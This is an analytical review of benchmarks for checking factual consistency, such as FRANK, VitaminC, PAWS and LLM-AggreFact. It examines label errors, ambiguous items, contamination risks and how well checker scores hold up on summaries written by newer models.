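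Like VitaminC, the synthetic training data in *MiniCheck* pairs one claim with nearly identical documents, some of which support it and some of which don't, but it doesn't use VitaminC's items. Removing this data from training lowered average balanced accuracy on a collection of mostly model-written claims from 74.7% to 59.9% with a fixed threshold, and from 75.1% to 69.1% with tuned thresholds. Training on contrasting evidence can therefore help a lot on other kinds of text. Since a checker can learn this skill without VitaminC, developers could keep VitaminC for testing only.

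### What a language model may have read

Prompted language models often have no available list of training data to inspect. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2023 warning that, because ChatGPT's development is closed, no one can rule out that it had seen a given test. The warning describes a risk without measuring whether the models had seen the test data, and it concerns models that are now long out of date.

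Large language models have very probably read many of the Wikipedia pages behind VitaminC and PAWS, and many CNN and BBC stories. This alone reveals few answers, because knowing an article by heart doesn't show whether a particular summary of it contains an error, and on VitaminC a remembered fact is right for only one of the two versions of the evidence. Reading the test items with their labels would be more serious. This could have happened to any recent model, since all three datasets have been free to download for years.

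Two tests could detect this contamination without access to the training data. One is to edit the evidence so that the correct label changes. A model that has memorized the item will tend to repeat the old label. The other is to write new items by the original procedure, using texts that appeared after the model's training ended, and compare the model's accuracy on old and new items of similar difficulty. VitaminC suits the second test because Wikipedia's editors make new factual edits every day. FRANK would cost more to extend because each new summary needs three trained annotators.

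## Wrong and disputable labels

FRANK, VitaminC and PAWS contain labeling mistakes, which a model that had memorized their labels would repeat. For *TRUE*, researchers reread three groups of items from its 11 datasets. Of the 80 items on which all three leading checkers (the NLI model trained on ANLI, SummaC-ZS and Q²) disagreed with the label, 35 were mislabeled. So were 27 of 100 items on which one or two of the checkers disagreed with the label, and 10 of 100 items drawn at random.

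When three good checkers all disagree with a label, the label is wrong nearly half the time. The random sample better represents the datasets as a whole, but it is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The paper gives no separate rates for FRANK, VitaminC and PAWS.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a checker's true accuracy is $a$, that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. The checker agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its apparent accuracy is

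$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

The table applies this to labels of which 10% are wrong.

| True accuracy | Checker and label both right | Both wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |

The checker with 95% accuracy appears to fail on 14% of the items, but about two thirds of those apparent failures are mistakes in the labels. Its measured lead over the weaker checker shrinks from five points to four. If the two classes are the same size, AUC shrinks in the same way, so a true AUC of 95 is measured as 86.

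Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the checkers' own mistakes lower the checkers' scores and bring them closer together, but on average they don't change the ranking. Mistakes that a checker shares with the annotators can reverse it. For example, if annotators overlooked every wrong date and this made 10% of the labels wrong, a checker that also overlooks wrong dates but is otherwise perfect would score 100%, while one that makes no mistakes would score 90%.

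Wrong labels also distort balanced accuracy more when one class is small. Suppose 900 of 1,000 summaries are consistent and annotators mislabel 5% of each class. They would label 140 summaries inconsistent, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. A perfect checker would score 95% accuracy against these labels but only 84% balanced accuracy, because it would disagree with almost a third of the "inconsistent" labels.

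### Error rates for VitaminC and PAWS

Nahum and colleagues estimated label error rates for four of the datasets in *TRUE*, using 160 items from each. They combined the verdicts of four language models, each run with four prompts. Where the combined verdict differed from the label, two of the researchers judged the item again without seeing either answer, then discussed any disagreements.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the researchers changed | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
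|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

VitaminC and PAWS did best of the four datasets. PAWS probably benefited from its rule that at least four of five raters had to agree. The researchers sided with the original label in most of the PAWS disputes. FRANK was not one of the four, and the figure for MNBM is weak evidence about FRANK's labels because FRANK's annotators relabelled the MNBM summaries.

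If 8.1% of VitaminC's labels were wrong at random, no checker could reach an AUC above about 92 on it, or above about 96 if the error rate were at its lower bound. AlignScore reaches 98.4. On PAWS the limits would be about 94 and 97, and AlignScore reaches 98.3. AlignScore was trained on both datasets, so it has probably learned to predict many of the labels that Nahum and colleagues would change. A score in the high 90s on these datasets may therefore partly measure how well a checker reproduces the annotators' habits.

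The corrections also changed the ranking of the nine models that Nahum and colleagues compared. GPT-4's AUC rose from 81 to 93, which moved it from third place to first. A DeBERTa model trained on the original labels of other items from the same datasets fell from 84 to 80, and from second place to eighth. It dropped in rank mostly because the language models' scores rose. The correction method favours those models, because the researchers reread only items on which the combined verdict of four models, including GPT-4, disagreed with the label. Any correction could therefore only bring the labels closer to that verdict.

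### Disputed items from 14 benchmarks

Seo and colleagues did a similar but larger study and, unlike Nahum and colleagues, kept a separate category for items without a clear answer. They added three datasets to the 11 in LLM-AggreFact: SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that need several documents) and CoverBench (complex sources such as tables). A language model first removed about 42% of the examples because their statements could not be checked without more context. In "This is not considered overpopulation", for example, the reader can't tell what "this" refers to. The researchers then dropped statements copied from their source and balanced the labels, which left 1,749 items.

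They then narrowed these down in three steps:

- Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and gave reasons. In 40% of the items, at least one of them disagreed with the label.
- GPT-4o-mini assessed the reasons for completeness, logical coherence and soundness. Only 344 items passed all three assessments.
- Two of the researchers read each of the 344 items, which took about four minutes apiece. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

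The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the items at first, so the researchers rechecked many of the items they disagreed on to separate mistakes from real disagreement. They judged 117 items mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. In the remaining 68, the label was right and the model was wrong. The mislabelled and ambiguous items make up about 16% of the 1,749. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data and didn't read every item.

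The ambiguous items fall into four main kinds.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What makes the label debatable |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source is incomplete or indirect. For example, it gives only part of a name and the statement gives the full name. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know something that the source doesn't explain, such as that H₂O is water. |
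| Numerical | 10.1% | The answer depends on how much rounding is acceptable, as with 1,000.3 and 1,000. |

The other 2.5% fit none of these kinds. One item can belong to several kinds. In a football story from the CNN/DailyMail data, a language model accepted a statement because it treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same club. A reader who follows English football would too, but another reader might find the statement unsupported.

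Ding and colleagues found similar cases in FaithBench, another collection of labelled summaries. One article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the annotators accepted the date, although the article never gives the year. In another, Turkey says that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the right label depends on whose airspace that is.

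Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 1,590 items, which they call CLEARFACTS. The ambiguous items form a second set, GRAYFACTS. The table gives macro F1 for six of the nine checkers they ranked. None of these models is current, but the changes in rank are still useful.

| Checker | Before corrections | CLEARFACTS | GRAYFACTS, original labels |
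|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. Its exact rank matters less, because it was only half a point behind fourth place and sampling error on a set of this size is about one point.

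The corrections mostly reduced the number of "not attributable" items. The sample started with about 870 items of each label, and CLEARFACTS has 897 "attributable" items and 693 "not attributable" ones. The change was largest in the subset of CNN/DailyMail summaries, where at most 21 of the 47 "not attributable" items kept that label. In the XSum subset, 49 of the 50 remained. Small samples can exaggerate such differences, but a rare class also tends to have a larger share of wrong labels. In SummEval, one of the sources of the CNN/DailyMail subset, over 80% of the summaries are consistent. Drawing equal numbers of both labels from such data gives the doubtful "inconsistent" labels far more weight than they have in the full dataset.

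### The items that nobody reread

Seo and colleagues reread only items on which a language model had disputed the label. If the models and the annotators made the same mistake, the item stayed in CLEARFACTS with its wrong label. The researchers acknowledge this and say their preliminary experiments pointed to few such cases.

The selection also affects the ranking. On GRAYFACTS, o1 has a macro F1 of 9.4, while random guessing would give about 40 to 50. One explanation is that an item could enter GRAYFACTS only if a language model's verdict differed from its original label, and models of the same type tend to differ from the same labels. This is simpler than Seo and colleagues' suggestion that the benchmarks handle ambiguous cases differently, which alone would pull scores towards chance, not far below it. The verdicts of MiniCheck, which is trained specifically for checking, differed from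 those labels less often, so removing these items hurt MiniCheck's score more than its rivals' scores. MiniCheck also could not gain from items where it was right but the label and the four language models were wrong.

Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, which removes the most direct advantage but not the advantage that similar models share. MiniCheck's fall is good evidence that a ranking can depend on disputed labels, but weaker evidence that o1 is the better checker.

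In a second study, *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each faulty summary. They told a language model to list every possible error, even if some were false alarms, and then judged its suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers also dropped 181 items, from both classes, because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was a real error. This left only 284 summaries in the consistent class. Two people who judged the same 150 items agreed on 88% of them (a kappa of 0.73).

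Seo and colleagues mostly found labels that were too strict, while Peisakhovsky and colleagues found many that were too lenient. The two studies used different datasets and also gave the models different instructions. Seo and colleagues asked for a verdict on each statement. In the tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, language models missed more inconsistent summaries when they answered only yes or no than when they had to list the errors. A search based on plain verdicts will therefore tend to miss faulty summaries that annotators wrongly accepted.

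Even a model that lists errors tends to overlook information that is true but missing from the source. This was the most common kind of error that the four models in the study missed. When annotators replaced such additions with false ones, for example by naming a different city, detection rose to 88.1%. Human annotators who know the subject may well overlook the same additions, in which case no dispute arises.

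A model's argument may also sway the person who rereads an item. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured this by mixing claims with known labels into reports that specialists with PhD-level training were checking. Most of these claims were made by inserting an error into a true sentence. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the known claims correctly. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger AI systems, and their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round and 90.9% after the third.

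In the first round, specialists who had been wrong accepted a correct verdict from the system in 80% of cases, while those who had been right accepted a wrong one in about one case in six. Rereading with a model's help therefore did much more good than harm. Checking a research report can take hours of reading in the literature, so the initial 60.8% can't be used as an estimate for annotators who compare a short summary with one article.

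Huang and colleagues also reviewed their own checker's disagreements with older benchmarks. The review raised the checker's estimated accuracy by about ten points on SciFact, to 94.7%, and by eleven on Factcheck-Bench, to 93.0%. As in the other studies, the review covered only disagreements, so it could raise the checker's score but not lower it.

### Worked examples and unstated rules

Having people reread a random sample, as in *TRUE*, avoids the selection problem, but it doesn't settle the right label when the source has "Red Devils" and the summary has "United". Each benchmark's annotators follow some rule for such cases, but the rule is often unwritten.

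An experiment by Seo and colleagues suggests that these rules affect scores even on clear items. They added nine worked examples to the prompt, three each for attributable, not attributable and contradictory statements. This raised the CLEARFACTS scores of 11 of the 12 language models they tested. The table gives macro F1 for five of these models.

| Model | Instructions only | With nine examples |
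|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |

The choice of examples hardly mattered. With four other sets of nine, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4.

Nine examples can show a model how strict to be, even though they are too few to teach it much about reading. The results on the ambiguous items support this interpretation. Without examples, o1 accepted 84% of the items that depended on outside knowledge, 81% of the linguistically ambiguous ones and 87% of the contextually ambiguous ones. With examples, these rates fell to 53%, 55% and 60%. The examples came from ANLI and synthetic data, so they couldn't have taught o1 the particular labeling habits of any one of the 14 benchmarks. They apparently gave it a general standard that the written instructions did not specify.

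A checker trained on thousands of labelled pairs learns a standard of strictness from them, but a prompted model has to infer one from a few lines of instructions. When the two are compared, some of the prompted model's apparent errors will come from inferring the wrong standard.

### One label for a whole summary

Nearly all benchmarks state the rule that a single unsupported sentence makes a summary inconsistent. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether annotators follow this rule when they give one verdict on a whole summary. Suppose a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.67. The rule uses the lowest score, but an annotator with a good overall impression of the summary may use something closer to the average.

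Most of the datasets have no labels for single sentences, so the researchers used five open language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to score each sentence. For each model, they computed how well the lowest and the average sentence scores correlated with the label of the whole summary. If the model scored sentences perfectly and the annotators followed the strict rule, the lowest score would match the label every time, and the average would match it less closely. A better fit for the average therefore suggests that the annotators didn't follow the rule.

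Comparing the lowest and average sentence scores is only valid if the models judge sentences accurately enough. If a model wrongly flags one sentence in a correct three-sentence summary, the lowest score falls from 1 to 0, but the average falls by only a third. Zhang, Feng and Zhou therefore calculated how many sentences a model could misjudge before these errors alone made the average fit better. They estimated the models' actual error rates from 25 hand-labelled summaries per collection.

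The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models. The last two columns come from a separate manual check of summaries that were labelled faithful even though all five models had flagged a sentence in them, whether the same sentence or different ones.

| Collection | Lowest score | Average score | Models for which the average fits better | "Faithful" summaries with objections from all five models | Sentences rejected by all five that were really wrong |
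|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |

The two collections with the clearest results are poor tests of the idea. No annotator judged the summaries in HaluEval. The highlights published with CNN and Daily Mail stories were assumed to be faithful, and ChatGPT wrote unfaithful versions. The highlights sometimes contain links and teasers for other stories, which could produce the same pattern without any averaging. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers and claims, not summaries, and 54% of the sentences checked by hand were fragments or otherwise unclear.

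AggreFact-CNN, in which FRANK supplies 250 of the 1,017 summaries, provides little evidence either way. Averaging the scores never gives a correlation more than about 0.02 higher than taking the lowest score, and each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.1. The five models' estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, below the permitted 17.5%, but all their uncertainty ranges extend above that limit. A small gap also doesn't prove that the labels are strict, because a simulation by Zhang, Feng and Zhou found that the gap would be only 0.03 even if 60% of the labels followed a majority of the sentences.

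The manual check is more persuasive, because it found errors in summaries that annotators had passed. One summary from SummEval says that Barcelona are six points clear, when the article says that the manager is six games away from winning the title. Some of the other confirmed errors are trivial, such as a prompt to click for more Manchester United news. It is also unclear from the check whether an annotator noticed an error and forgave it or missed it, but in both cases a strict checker loses points for correctly flagging the error.

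### What FRANK's sentence labels prevent

FRANK's annotators judged single sentences, so they gave no overall verdict that could have followed an average. The researchers applied the strict rule afterwards.

This protects FRANK only in part. An annotator can still forgive one wrong detail in a sentence that is otherwise correct, and every XSum summary is a single sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou looked for this effect in TofuEval and MSumBench, two other datasets with human sentence labels. They used a language model to split each sentence into about five small claims. In all ten comparisons, the average claim score matched the human label better than the lowest claim score did. People then checked 20 sentences that annotators had accepted but all five models had flagged, and confirmed a real error in 9. In one of these, a resolution passed "with unanimous support", although the source reports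 only that the ayes had it. The other 11 were false alarms or unclear, so part of the pattern comes from the models' mistakes.

With sentence labels, false alarms also add up. If annotators wrongly reject 3% of correct sentences, the strict rule will label $1 - 0.97^3 = 8.7\%$ of fully correct three-sentence summaries inconsistent. This may be one reason why so many "not attributable" labels in the CNN/DailyMail subset of Seo and colleagues were not upheld on a second reading.

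Combining votes and sentences in a different order can change a label. *TRUE* takes the majority vote on each sentence and then combines the sentence labels. According to Zhang, Feng and Zhou, the conversion in SummaC, which AggreFact also uses, labels a summary consistent if most annotators found no error anywhere in it. Suppose one annotator objects only to the first sentence of a two-sentence summary, another only to the second, and the third to nothing. Each sentence passes by two votes to one, so the summary is consistent under *TRUE*'s rule. It is inconsistent under SummaC's rule, because two of the three annotators found an error.

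## Whether the scores hold for summaries by current models

The summaries in FRANK come from nine systems dating from 2015 to 2020, and VitaminC and PAWS contain no summaries. A checker's score on these datasets is evidence of how well it handles current summaries only if checkers that find old or artificial errors also find new ones. Two larger collections, AggreFact (2022) and LLM-AggreFact (2024), make it possible to test this.

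### Older and newer summarizers

Tang and colleagues built AggreFact because they suspected that checkers had improved mainly on errors that newer summarizers no longer make. They pooled nine labelled datasets of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries, including FRANK, SummEval and MNBM, and removed duplicates. They sorted the summaries into three generations by the system that wrote them: old systems such as the pointer-generator, early Transformer models such as BERTSum, and the newest group, BART, T5 and PEGASUS. Old systems wrote 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so a single score on those summaries mostly measures how well a checker finds the errors of old systems.

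The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the nine checkers, with a separate threshold for each dataset and generation.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail: old | Middle | Newest | XSum: old | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
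| ChatGPT, asked for yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the nine checkers' average score falls from 72.6% on summaries by the old systems to 59.8% on summaries by the newest. On XSum it doesn't fall, perhaps because the checkers were already poor at judging the old systems' summaries there.

The drop on CNN/DailyMail could come from the datasets instead of the summarizers, since different teams labelled different generations. FRANK is useful here because the same annotators judged summaries of the same 250 articles by systems from all three generations. These are the balanced accuracies on its CNN/DailyMail half:

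| Checker | Three old systems | BERTSum | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 77.3 | 64.6 | 54.7 |
| SummaC-Conv | 72.8 | 63.4 | 60.1 |
| DAE | 70.4 | 57.4 | 69.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 69.2 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| QuestEval | 66.9 | 55.6 | 62.6 |

QAFactEval does well on summaries by the old systems but barely better than chance on those by BART. The BART column covers only 175 summaries, about 40 of them inconsistent, so each figure in it is uncertain by roughly nine points either way. That uncertainty is too small to explain QAFactEval's 23-point drop.

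I don't think subtler errors explain the whole drop, though. The old group mixes three systems with error rates from 27% to 75%, so a checker can raise its score there by recognizing the clumsy style of the worst one, which it can't do when all the summaries come from BART.

### The change in error types

Four of the nine datasets label errors by type. Tang and colleagues sorted these errors into intrinsic ones, which distort the source, and extrinsic ones, which add to it. About half of the errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries are extrinsic, and the share is slightly lower for newer systems. In XSum summaries, the share is about 70% for both older and newer systems.

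The evidence that the mix of errors hardly changed is weak, because error labels differ more between annotators than between generations of models. FRANK and MNBM label the same XSum summaries, but the distribution of error types differs greatly between them. BART's XSum summaries have more intrinsic errors in one dataset and more extrinsic noun-phrase errors in another.

Even for the same type of error, detection rates vary between datasets. QAFactEval flagged 79% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries whose only error was an added noun phrase, but 55% of such XSum summaries. ChatGPT with a yes/no prompt flagged 63% and 74%, respectively. About 90% of the summaries in this comparison came from the two older generations of models, so it provides little evidence about the newest.

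### From summaries to any text with a source

AggreFact contains no summaries by large language models, and Tang and colleagues recommended adding some. *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, on the grounds that checking a summary and checking an answer against retrieved documents are the same task. LLM-AggreFact began with ten datasets and later added RAGTruth. The table uses test-set counts from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

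| Dataset | Text to be checked | Items | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact, XSum | summaries by the same kinds of system | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval, MediaSum | sentences from language models' summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval, MeetingBank | the same for city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| RAGTruth | language models' output based on supplied documents | 16,371 | 8% |
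| ClaimVerify | sentences from AI search engines' answers | 1,088 | 27% |
| LFQA | sentences from long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | sentences from answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| REVEAL | steps in models' chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | single facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources | 358 | 69% |

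*MiniCheck* left out datasets such as HaluEval, in which a model was told to make mistakes, because such errors are unnatural. It also left out VitaminC and PAWS, which the same criterion would exclude because most of their mismatches are deliberate too.

LLM-AggreFact includes only the summaries in AggreFact by the newest generation of models. From FRANK, that leaves 250 BART summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, 175 of them in the test set. If BART's overall error rate in FRANK (23.8%) holds for those 175, they include about 40 of the 57 unsupported summaries in the CNN/DailyMail part. A checker's measured ability to find errors in that part may therefore depend mostly on FRANK's labels.

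The collection is also aging. All 11 datasets date from 2024 or earlier, so none contains text by a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Scores on LLM-AggreFact in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the best MiniCheck model came within a point of GPT-4. Later, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* named a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model the best so far. Hobbs and Hinson report that "decision models" held the top five places on 15 November 2026. These models answer a typed question with a probability instead of generating text.

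The table compares balanced accuracies on the ten original datasets. The 2026 averages are recalculated without RAGTruth.

| Checker | Tested | Ten datasets | CNN/DailyMail part | XSum part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 71.4 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | 2024 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| Jev | 2026 | 77.9 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
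| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

AlignScore's result suggests that high scores on older benchmarks may not hold for summaries by current models. Its AUC on FRANK is 88.7, but its balanced accuracy on the CNN/DailyMail part here is close to chance with the standard threshold and only 62.6% with a tuned one. AUC is usually somewhat higher than balanced accuracy, but that difference doesn't usually account for a 26-point gap.

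Over all 11 datasets, GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max both score 79.5. GauntletScore queries two decision models, and usually a general-purpose language model, about each part of a claim, then combines the answers by a fixed rule. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, report a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5, so it has no demonstrable lead. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general-purpose model scored 79.6 when given one question per claim, while the whole system scored 80.0.

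Progress since GPT-4 has been uneven. nimble-v4-max scores about eight points higher than GPT-4 on ClaimVerify and seven higher on WiCE, but only one higher on the CNN/DailyMail part. The two decision models inside GauntletScore, each used alone, detected 21 and 19 of the 57 unsupported summaries in that part.

One reason may be length, since the items in this part are whole summaries averaging 58 words, whereas the other datasets mostly have single sentences. An unsupported summary is typically wrong in only one detail, which is easy to miss among several correct sentences. GauntletScore checks the parts of a summary separately and caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. In *MiniCheck*, splitting summaries into single facts also raised GPT-4's score on this part from 66.7 to 70.1, but lowered the Flan-T5 model's from 69.9 to 65.9. With so few unsupported summaries, GauntletScore's own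 figure could be anywhere from 70 to 83.

Incorrect labels may be another reason. Seo and colleagues upheld fewer than half of the "not attributable" labels in their sample of CNN/DailyMail summaries, so some of the summaries that checkers appear to accept wrongly may be supported by their source articles.

### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries by ten language models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators could mark a passage as "questionable" or "benign" as well as hallucinated. Checkers reached only about 50% accuracy on this benchmark.

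The selection of articles explains much of this. *FaithBench* uses 75 articles whose summaries existing checkers had often disagreed about. If two checkers always disagree about whether a summary is consistent, exactly one of them is right each time, so their average accuracy is 50% however good they are on ordinary summaries. *FaithBench* warns that its ranking of checkers doesn't carry over to all summaries.

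A year later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported much higher balanced accuracies on the same data: 84.0% for o3-mini, 79.5% for GPT-4o and 71.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures are for a prompting method called FaithJudge, which may account for much of the improvement.

Summaries by newer models still contain errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara, on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. But an automatic checker produces these rates, and a checker that rejects correct paraphrases would overstate the hallucination rate of a model that paraphrases.

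### Recent models on the three older datasets

Bai and colleagues tested several language models on FRANK, both halves together, with consistent/inconsistent labels. The table gives their balanced accuracies.

| Model | No example in the prompt | One example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.5 | 75.7 |
| o3 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
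| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.9 | 63.4 |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Their ranking also depends heavily on the prompt. Adding one example to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by ten points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and almost any other model in the table.

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested three models on PAWS without training them for the task. The decision model Jev classified 85.0% of the 8,000 test pairs correctly, Qwen3.8-27B 83.6% and the small Gemma-4-E4B 74.1%. BERT reached 90.4% in 2019 after training on PAWS. This training teaches a model the raters' standard for a paraphrase as well as attention to word order, so BERT's higher score doesn't mean that it understands the sentences better. The two open models, Qwen and Gemma, had to answer without reasoning first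 and might score higher with it.

Aarnes and Setty (2026) report VitaminC results only for numerical edits, and Qwen3-8B was already right on these 91% of the time without further training.

### Errors inserted on purpose

Benchmark builders can also add errors to a correct text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) did this to the reference answers, mostly from Wikipedia, for 100 questions that people had typed into Google. A language model paraphrased each answer. A program then picked out facts such as names and quantities, dropped those already in the question, and kept the most important 80% of the rest. It divided these into four groups, and a language model falsified one more group at each step, producing five versions of every answer, from level 0 (correct) to level 4.

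In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from 4 July to 5 August 1776, then to 1781, and by level 4 the colonies are escaping Spanish rather than British rule.

The researchers compared two ways of scoring an answer against the reference. Either a language model judges the whole answer, or a pipeline splits the texts into single claims, checks each claim and combines the results. The scores should fall as the level rises, so the ideal correlation is −1.

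| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation (order only) |
|---|---|---|
| Six open language models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, a pipeline using GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Pipeline with an open language model and a small NLI model | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines detect factual errors better. I think the results support something narrower. Suppose a judge gives every correct answer a 1 and every falsified answer a 0, without a single mistake. For levels 0 to 4, the covariance of level and score is −0.4 and the variances are 2 and 0.16, so

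$$r = \frac{-0.4}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.16}} \approx -0.71.$$

A perfect detector would therefore do no better by Pearson correlation than the best language-model judges in the table. The test favors methods that measure how much of an answer is wrong, which a pipeline that counts claims does almost by design. It can't show which method better detects whether an answer contains any error. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its experiments are unchanged from a 2025 workshop paper, so they don't cover current judges either.

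The falsified answers resemble VitaminC's edits more than PAWS's swaps, because they replace a detail instead of moving words around. But this study changes the answer and keeps the reference, so a judge could spot some mistakes without looking at the reference. In the first falsified version of the Independence Day answer, for example, Congress adopts the Declaration on 5 August, after voting for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". VitaminC's pairs rule this out because they change the evidence and keep the claim the same.

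### Reasons to keep the older sets

Natural errors by recent models are the best test of whether a checker works on such errors, but they make it hard to find out why a checker fails. LLM-AggreFact gives each item one label and no error type, so when a checker misses 36 of 57 unsupported summaries, the score doesn't show whether it overlooks wrong names, misplaced pronouns or invented details. FRANK's annotators recorded error types for the BART summaries that LLM-AggreFact reuses, so researchers could look up many of the missing types.

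A controlled test can also reveal differences that a broad average hides. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev scored only three points higher than Gemma-4-E4B on LLM-AggreFact (78.6 against 75.6), but 11 points higher on PAWS. A developer choosing between the two models would want to know that Gemma-4-E4B is much worse at telling apart sentences with nearly the same words, though three models are too few to show how the two benchmarks relate in general.

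FRANK scores from different years are less comparable than they seem, because researchers have changed how they score the items, even though the items have stayed the same since 2021. SummaC-ZS had a balanced accuracy of 79.0% on FRANK in 2021, and GPT-5 has 76.5%, but SummaC-ZS used a threshold tuned on other FRANK summaries, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. To measure progress, someone would have to run both on the same items with the same label conversion, and give both the same opportunity to adjust to how strict FRANK's annotators were.
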